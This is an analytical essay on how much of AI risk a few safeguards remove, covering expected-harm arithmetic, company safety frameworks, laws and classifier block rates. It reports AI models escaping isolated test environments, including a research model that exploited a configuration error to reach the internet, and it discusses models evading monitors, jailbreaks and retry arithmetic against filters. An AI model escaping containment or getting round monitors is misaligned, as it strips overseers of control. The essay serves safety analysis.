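# How much evidence supports claims that a few safeguards remove most AI risk

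## What it means for a few safeguards to remove most of a risk

A safeguard is a technical, organisational or legal measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Safeguards against the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) include filters that block dangerous requests, human review of what an AI system does, security for the systems, and laws. No one can apply all of them everywhere, so people who build, study and regulate AI often argue that a few well-chosen safeguards would remove most of the risk. People in other fields made similar claims long before. Whether such a claim is true depends on how much of the harm arises where the safeguards apply, and on what "most of the risk" means.

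Ozzie Gooen's *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) gives a concrete version of the claim for AI. Gooen starts from a standard objection to expensive safety measures: a company that pays for them will lose business to one that doesn't. The objection depends on the company paying the extra cost, the "safety tax", on every action its AI takes. Suppose the company instead spends a hundred times the usual amount on 0.1 percent of actions. The average cost per action then rises from 1 to 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, or about 10 percent. Gooen proposes reserving costly, specialised AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for the under 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, and hopes this would bring "much or most of the available AI safety benefit".

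The money could buy more checking while the AI works, or models that developers have vetted more heavily. Gooen thinks some of the critical tasks are fairly obvious, such as developing frontier models or migrating a major corporate database. Companies could also redesign their work to confine the dangerous steps to a few tasks, much as they already give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account.

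The cost can be calculated, but it is sensitive to the share of actions covered. Applying the same hundredfold spending to a full 1 percent of actions roughly doubles the total cost. The benefit is assumed, as Gooen doesn't estimate how much of the danger is in the top 1 percent of tasks. Gooen also concedes that risk might be spread so widely across tasks that nobody could concentrate the protection, but doesn't expect this and "could be convinced otherwise".

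The concentration assumption, that a few sources cause most of the harm, is much older than AI. It is commonly known as the Pareto principle or the 80/20 rule, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the unequal distribution of wealth. The general rule came from Joseph Juran, an American quality engineer who also coined the phrase "vital few and trivial many." In the mid-1920s, Juran noticed that when he arranged a long list of manufacturing defects by frequency, a few kinds accounted for most of the total. He saw the same pattern in absenteeism and in the causes of car accidents, learned of Pareto's work from a manager at General Motors, and named the rule after Pareto in a 1951 handbook. Juran retracted the attribution in *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa* (1974), but the name was already in common use.

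Juran began with a list of defects that had already happened and ranked them by frequency, which is sensible when defects cost about the same to fix. No such list exists for AI catastrophes, and AI harms differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

### The arithmetic of the claim

To say that a safeguard removes 70 percent of a risk, one must be able to express the risk as a quantity. The usual choice is expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying each possible event's probability by the size of its loss and adding up the results. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk that draws on a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on the misuse of AI should also be based on expected harm.

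In a well-known objection, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that "probability times consequence" is misleading because it gives the same score to a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They preferred to describe a risk by a curve that shows how likely the damage is to exceed each possible level. People who claim that a few safeguards suffice almost always give a single percentage instead. If risk is to be summarized in one number, expected harm at least counts both how often things go wrong and how badly.

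Baseline risk is the risk without the safeguard, and residual risk is the risk that remains with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses "baseline harm" differently, to mean the harm people would do with no AI at all, and separates it from the harm AI adds. The percentage of risk a safeguard removes depends on whether it is measured against the total risk or only the risk AI adds. If AI raises the expected harm from some kind of attack from 100 to 150, a safeguard that cancels AI's contribution removes all of the added risk and a third of the total.

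A pathway is one chain of steps from a source of danger to a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps several. In the one for biological weapons, the source is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For pathways that begin with a technical failure, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) splits the expected loss into three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. Suppose an AI agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, the controls miss one wrong payment in ten, and each missed one costs $500 on average. The expected loss per payment is 0.001 × 0.1 × $500, or five cents.

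Safety tests mostly provide evidence about the middle factor. They usually produce a block rate, the share of test attempts that a safeguard stops. This is not the same as the share of harm prevented, because some attempts would do far more damage than others. Some blocked harm may also return through another pathway, tool or target, which is called displacement.

These quantities combine in a short formula:

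F = (1 − d) × Σ (w × e)

Here F is the fraction of baseline expected harm that the safeguards remove. For each pathway, w is its share of the baseline harm and e is the fraction of that pathway's harm that the safeguards stop. Σ means adding up the products over all pathways, and d is the fraction of the stopped harm that returns by displacement. If the total baseline harm is H, a pathway with share w contributes w × H, and the safeguards stop w × e × H of it. Adding up the stopped harm over all pathways, subtracting the part that returns and dividing by H gives F.

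Suppose three pathways account for 50, 20 and 10 percent of the harm, and safeguards cut each by 90 percent. They stop 45 + 18 + 9 = 72 percent of the total. If a quarter of the stopped harm returns elsewhere, the reduction falls to 0.75 × 72 = 54 percent. The remaining 46 percent consists of 20 points from unguarded pathways, 8 that got through the safeguards, and 18 that returned elsewhere. Even perfect safeguards on those three pathways could remove at most 80 percent of the harm. If more than about 31 percent of the stopped harm returns, the safeguards remove less than half of the total, even though each still stops 90 percent of the harm in its own pathway.

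Since H cancels out, a person can claim a 72 percent reduction without knowing how large the risk is. But a regulator needs to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on H. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which follows international standards on this point, describes the aim of mitigation as reducing a risk to an acceptable level.

Health planners routinely use nearly the same calculation. The Lives Saved Tool, a computer model that estimates how many child deaths a health programme would prevent, multiplies the share of deaths due to each cause by the fraction of those deaths that the programme's measures prevent. *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover, 2011) works through an example in which wider use of oral rehydration salts cuts deaths from diarrhoea by 28.8 percent and zinc tablets cut them by 25 percent.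 Together they cut these deaths by 46.6 percent rather than the 53.8 percent you would get by adding the two figures, because zinc can only prevent deaths that the salts have not already prevented. If diarrhoea causes 20 percent of all deaths in the age group, overall deaths fall by about 9 percent. The tool also allows for something like displacement, since a baby who survives the first month is then exposed to the risks of later childhood.

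The tool comes with cause-of-death data for more than 80 countries and effectiveness estimates from research reviews. There are no comparable data on AI catastrophes, so anyone estimating how much safeguards reduce that risk has to assume values that a health planner can look up.

### Six assumptions

A few safeguards can remove most of a risk only if the harm is concentrated in a few pathways, people know in advance which ones, the safeguards work on them, little of the harm moves to other pathways, the safeguards do not fail together, and each pathway's share of the harm stays stable.

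It is disputed whether the risk of the worst AI outcomes is concentrated in a few places. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by a single overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the systemic risks of incremental AI development, cites the accumulative idea. If the danger is accumulative, no small set of tasks contains it, so Gooen's plan could do little to reduce it. Expert opinion doesn't point to a single dominant source either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, four different AI risks were each given a 7 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe even after practical efforts to reduce them. These sources don't refute concentration, because each of those four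 risks might still arise through a few pathways, and the accumulative scenario is an argument that doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from each source.

Even if there are only a few pathways to harm, analysts may not know them all in advance. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of a famous study of nuclear reactor safety, who worried about accidents the analysts had not thought of. They agreed that the critic had a point, and proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability, given that nothing in it has happened yet. If the analysts' list covers only four fifths of the true harm, every share on it shrinks by a fifth, and the 72 percent in the example becomes about 58 percent. For a technology as young as AI, the fact that no unlisted disaster has occurred yet seems weak evidence that the "other" category is small.

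The safeguards also have to work against real failures and real adversaries. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that sophisticated actors can get around current methods and that the overall effectiveness of safeguards remains uncertain. It attributed this uncertainty to a shortage of shared ways to measure how safeguards perform in the real world. This means nobody has good values for e in the formula.

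On displacement there is real evidence, and it comes from policing. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. Researchers had looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26 percent of cases. In 27 percent they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's own target, which would make d negative. A smaller set of 13 studies allowed a comparison of sizes. When crime did move to nearby places, the amount was on average smaller than the project's gain. (The 26 percent is the share of examinations that found any displacement. It is not the share of crime that moved, so it can't stand in for d.)

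This is more encouraging than the common belief that blocked offenders go elsewhere, but it may not carry over to the AI cases that matter most. The same guide reports that opportunists tend to give up, while career criminals are more likely to find new targets and learn new methods. By analogy, a filter on a chatbot might stop casual misusers for good, while determined ones might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's safeguards. If determined attackers account for much of the worst harm, d is high where w is high. The guide also warns that displacement can go undetected when offenders move to places that supply no data.

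When a claim relies on several safeguards against the same pathway, it matters whether the claim assumes they fail independently or together. Two safeguards that each stop 90 percent of attempts will together stop 99 percent if their failures are independent, but only 90 percent if the same trick defeats both (a common-cause failure).

The shares of risk shift partly because the safeguards work. In the worked example, before any displacement, the three guarded pathways end up with 5, 2 and 1 points of harm, while the unguarded ones still have 20. This leaves 71 percent of the remaining harm outside the original short list, so a second round of spending on the same safeguards would achieve very little. New AI capabilities can also change the shares. Srivastava proposes that evidence about a system should carry an expiry date and lapse when the parts it depends on change. The proposal is untested,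 but it would tie a claimed percentage reduction to a particular date.

### Three meanings of "most of the risk"

Even if we grant all six assumptions, "most of the risk" can mean most incidents, most expected harm, or most of the chance of a catastrophe. An incident count gives every event the same weight, while expected harm weights events by their size. The chance of catastrophe excludes events below some threshold and counts all those above it equally, so a disaster that kills a million people counts the same as one that kills a billion.

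An imaginary technology can cause three kinds of event. Minor incidents happen 1,000 times a year and cause 1 unit of harm each. A large catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cause 100,000 units. An extreme catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance and would cause 10 million. The expected harm per year is 1,000 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 units, and the chance of a catastrophe of either kind is about 1.1 percent. Three safeguards, each highly effective against its own target, score as follows.

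| Safeguard | Incidents removed | Expected harm removed | Chance of catastrophe removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops 95% of minor incidents | 95% | 8% | 0% |
| Cuts the chance of a large catastrophe by 90% | almost none | 8% | 82% |
| Cuts the chance of an extreme catastrophe by 90% | almost none | 75% | 8% |

An advocate of any one of these could correctly say, in one sense, that it removes most of the risk. Gooen's claim is about tasks "that carry catastrophic risk", so it uses the second or third sense, and a fall in everyday AI incidents would not confirm it.

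The gap between the first sense and the others has led to deaths. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries was a misleading indicator of how well BP was controlling the danger of fires, explosions and chemical releases. But 23 people had died at the site in the previous 30 years, and the unit that exploded had already had eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack.

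Figures from the Canadian province of Alberta suggest the same pattern across a whole workforce. The Safety Mag, a trade magazine, reported that between 2006 and 2010 the rate of claims for injuries that caused missed work fell by 37.3 percent, while deaths rose from 124 to 136. Injuries therefore fell a lot with no matching fall in deaths. The figures can't show that protection against deadly hazards got worse, because one is a rate and the other a count, and a difference of 12 deaths could easily be chance. A specialist interviewed by the magazine gave a plausible reason for the pattern: most injuries are sprains and strains, which could never have killed anyone, whereas deaths come from hazards such as falls from a height and contact with heavy equipment.

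The measure people choose also affects which risks they look for. The US workplace safety regulator had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and the CSB found that this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents like the one at Texas City.

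## How AI companies choose the few risks they guard against

Like those inspectors, companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, are most likely to find the dangers they have decided to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with a short list of dangers the company tests for, and the lists differ. Each framework also names the safeguards the company will add if a model becomes capable enough to pose those dangers.

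### Three lists

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still using to rate its models in late 2026, rests on a belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

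- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a credible account of how the capability could do harm on that scale.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

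Three capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria for full tracking: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear weapons are in a second tier that OpenAI researches but doesn't fully track, partly because studying them properly requires classified information. The same tier includes several ways a model might escape control, such as copying itself to other computers or sabotaging its own safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, citing its definition of severe harm and arguing that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories.

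The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. A third covers misaligned AI, meaning systems that act on goals their developers didn't intend, in settings where they could do lasting damage. The fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic gives no general test like OpenAI's five criteria. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other harms through its usage rules.

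Anthropic's list does not include cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that an earlier version of the policy acknowledged that AI-assisted attacks could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for automated research. It names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess".

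Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of automated AI research and misalignment. The company says it picked the areas where early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise. In each area, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level", the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. The company says little about what it left out, though it promises to keep looking for further areas.

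| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Critical level |
| Nuclear weapons | Research only | Not listed | Critical level |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Not listed | Critical level |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Dropped in 2025 | Not listed | Critical level, marked exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two critical levels |
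| Misaligned models | Research only | Threshold | Lower "tracked" level |

Chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research are the only two dangers with a full threshold on all three lists. If a few dangers account for most of the risk of AI catastrophe, these companies don't yet agree on which ones.

AI companies don't always guard most strongly against the danger that could kill the most people. Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, to recommend how well the industry should protect models against theft. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but only an enhanced level 2 for one that gives serious help with weapons. It reasons that the amateurs who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model. Anthropic also makes its most ambitious security plans for automated AI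 research, because a model that can speed up the development of its successors could quickly bring on all the other dangers. At the first of its two threshold levels, OpenAI's longest list of safeguards is for cyberattacks.

### If a model can do this, then add that

All three frameworks began with an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. In OpenAI's version, a model reaches "High" for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than 2021 tools in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong security and misuse safeguards for the model before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's 2025 rule was then to halt further development until it had specified what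 safeguards would be good enough for that level.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, because a model might otherwise cross one unnoticed between rounds of testing. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

If-then rules are attractive because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and companies can put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its highest threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards.

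In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic loosened that commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to doing the second part alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, including when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

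Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and asks developers for a strong argument that they have contained the risk. Outsiders trying to estimate how much risk these safeguards remove therefore have to judge each argument as it appears, instead of evaluating a known list of controls.

### None of the lists comes with a share

None of the three companies estimates what fraction of total AI risk its list covers. OpenAI states the concentration assumption as a belief. Google DeepMind comes close to making it true by definition, describing its thresholds as marking capabilities that "by definition pose the greatest risks of harm". If a model reaches none of them, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable under the framework. That is reasonable if the list is complete, but otherwise a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had listed.

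Anthropic gets closest to measuring total risk. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers the risk remaining from each listed threat after safeguards, gives an overall assessment, and weighs that against the benefits. On its web page, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", although the policy doesn't require a number. Even a good number would cover only the threats Anthropic had identified. To account for unidentified threats, Kaplan and Garrick proposed an "other" category with its own probability, which none of the frameworks has. OpenAI's second tier is the nearest equivalent, but OpenAI doesn't give it a probability.

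The companies use thresholds to decide where e in the earlier formula, the fraction of a pathway's harm that safeguards stop, needs to be high. They give no value for w, each pathway's share of the harm. Their documents support the claim that the risks they chose are among the worst dangers experts have thought of, which is a good reason to guard against them, but not the claim that guarding against them removes most of the risk.

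### OpenAI's layers from training to release

A company can also organise its safeguards by a model's stage of development or use, whatever the danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes layers of protection for research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises them. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

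During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated computing environments without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out. Monitors track everything its frontier research models do. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A separate control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output also stops if the control system goes down.

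Before employees can use a model that has access to the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it doesn't. Before public release, the model goes through further tests, some run by outsiders, and OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards took longer than planned.

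These layers have an advantage over a list of dangers because the company doesn't have to guess every pathway correctly. A monitor that can halt a job may work even when the model does something nobody predicted. An incident in September 2026 provides some evidence that layering helps. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The isolation failed, but the monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

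But one success doesn't show how often the layers work. Estimating how much harm they prevent would require knowing how many escapes the monitors missed and how bad those could have been. EconoTimes also reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolation is impossible to breach.

The layers could also fail together. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods might get around both its isolation and its monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. This would be a common-cause failure, as defined earlier, so Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity also matters for those other risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants full safety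 cases for training but finds it hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

### The lists in law

Lawmakers have adopted short lists too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

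California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not list manipulation as a separate category.

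These definitions cover harms of such different sizes that a safeguard could remove most catastrophic risk under one definition and little of it under another. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law, but it would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm and far short of the existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" that Anthropic has in mind.

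OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address both laws. The framework covers harmful manipulation, among other areas, so OpenAI now assesses for legal reasons a danger closely related to the one it had dropped under its own criteria a year earlier. This suggests that the risks on a list depend a good deal on who writes it.

The dangers that companies and lawmakers focus on overlap, but the groups didn't work independently, so the overlap is weaker evidence for their choices than it would be if they had. GovAI notes that the company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, and OpenAI says it drew its five criteria partly from a framework by Meta.

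### Arguments about narrow lists

The practical case for a narrow list is that good testing is scarce, and a longer list would spread the same people over more dangers. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but moved to every six after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

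Severity is also a good reason to guard against a particular risk. In the imaginary technology described earlier, the rarest event accounted for most of the expected harm, so a company that could guard against only one event should have chosen that one. Another good reason is that a risk can be measured, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

I find this last argument the weakest of the three when it decides which dangers make the list.

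How easily a danger can be measured may change, and it doesn't indicate how much harm the danger could do. Anthropic chose AI research partly because it was easier to assess, but by February 2026 the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and called the necessary judgements more subjective than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Google DeepMind took a different approach to manipulation. It put the danger on its list, marked the threshold as exploratory, and left the measurement to improve later.

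OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable also tends to exclude slow dangers. The accumulative catastrophes that Kasirzadeh describes, in which small harms build up over time, probably wouldn't qualify until it was too late to repair them. OpenAI can reply that it handles persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and that it can move a capability to full tracking as the research matures. Those measures may well work for everyday harms, but they leave persuasion outside the process that can delay a release.

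Another objection is that nobody can compare the thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies share many features but that each reflects a distinct approach. For automated AI research, Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, which means two years' progress in one. If a model's effective scale would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

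*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. For misuse, it calculates the expected yearly harm of each pathway by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for an expected harm of $100 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so AI adds $200 million. The method then multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open-weight models.

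Adding up such figures across pathways would give the shares that the company frameworks lack, but the inputs are uncertain. The paper takes $500 billion a year as the baseline harm from cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1 percent rise due to AI could mean $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Its success rates and multipliers are the researchers' own illustrative estimates. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. They had more success with automated AI research, where they avoided estimating harm and proposed a limit based on the observed rate of progress.

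Common thresholds would also help with displacement, which the companies already worry about. OpenAI and Google DeepMind in effect both expect much of the misuse they block to move to another company's model. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise counts weaker protections elsewhere as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. This reasoning applies less well to a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, because a rival's weaker safeguards don't make that escape more likely. Google DeepMind leaves rivals' models out of the corresponding assessment of its safeguards against misalignment.

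Even a well-chosen threshold helps only if the company acts when a model crosses it, and outsiders have limited ways to check whether it does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls OpenAI's High safeguard standard "super vague". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google DeepMind's latest framework, welcomes the changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

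The best evidence on whether companies act on evaluators' findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). It reviewed 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent testers, and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, so the figure doesn't measure how often they ignored a warning. It does mean that outsiders usually can't confirm that a dangerous finding led to a safeguard.

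## What a high block rate shows about harm prevented

The best-documented block rates are for Anthropic's classifiers, which screen both users' questions to its Claude models and the models' answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a 2025 test, a model with these classifiers stopped 95 percent of attempts. The harm prevented could be much more or much less than 95 percent, depending on who the attackers are, how often they retry, what they do after a refusal, and whether the answers would have helped them.

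### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but some people get past this training with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer anyway. The classifiers are a separate check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers built them. They first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote large numbers of example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers trained the classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

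The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell whether an answer is correct. One lucky answer therefore helps them much less than a method that reliably produces detailed answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the numbers a model already produces internally as it writes, takes so little compute that it can run on every exchange. It sends about 5.5 percent of them to a full classifier that evaluates the request and the answer together, and the system decides by combining the two scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same arrangement, a probe backed by a model that takes more compute to run.

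### What the tests measured

The 95 percent figure and the best-known human test come from different systems. In the human test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a prototype answer ten weapons questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

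Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks. They discarded any attempt that failed even against a model with no safety training, and measured the block rate on attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude's ordinary training blocked 14 percent of these attempts, and adding the classifiers raised that to over 95 percent. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

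A block rate depends heavily on which attempts are in the test. When the researchers replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts, 14 percent succeeded against Claude with only its ordinary training, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. Anthropic could have reported this as a 99.5 percent block rate, but 86 percent of the attempts would have failed without the classifiers, which stopped about 96 percent of the rest. In cybersecurity, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This makes the classifier useful against people who use that technique, but it is very weak evidence about techniques nobody has found yet.

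The 2026 system is clearly more practical. It refused 0.05 percent of a month's real traffic, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 percent to the computation required. Anthropic says the refusal rate is 87 percent lower than the original system's. But in the 2026 paper's comparison, a rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop didn't come from the new design.

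The new system probably protects better than the older design, but the test counts are too small to show by how much. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over roughly 1,700 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers of the older design had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance.

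The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues' paid testers found none in an intermediate version of the system either, but experts outside that programme later found some with a lot of effort.

### What happens when people try again

A block rate measures how often single attempts are stopped, but a person can make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 percent after 14 attempts and 95 percent after 60.

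Safeguards look much less effective when attackers can retry. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers with ten tries could still succeed about half the time at prompt injection, which it describes as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Developers reported these figures themselves, and the success rate had been falling slowly. If the tries were independent, a 50 percent success rate over ten tries would mean that the safeguards blocked each try about 93 percent of the time.

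Bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose a company closes an account after five blocked attempts. A user with one account then has a 23 percent chance of getting through. With three accounts they get 15 attempts, and the chance rises to 54 percent. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how well the company stops people from opening new accounts.

Companies can't ban users at the first alarm. Suppose one exchange in a million is an attempt to get help with a weapon. A system that refuses 0.05 percent of traffic will refuse 500 exchanges per million, at most one of them dangerous. Repeated alarms from the same user are much better evidence of a real attempt, which is why monitoring matters. Besides its classifiers, Anthropic also uses offline monitoring, access controls, payments to people who report jailbreaks, intelligence about attackers, and rapid fixes.

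The retry calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but they may be strongly correlated. In the extreme case, 5 percent of users know a method that always works and everyone else always fails. The block rate on the first attempt would still be 95 percent, but retrying would help no one.

| Attempts by each user | Independent attempts | Independent, with one account closed after five blocks | The same 5% of users always succeed |
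| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 23% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 23% | 5% |

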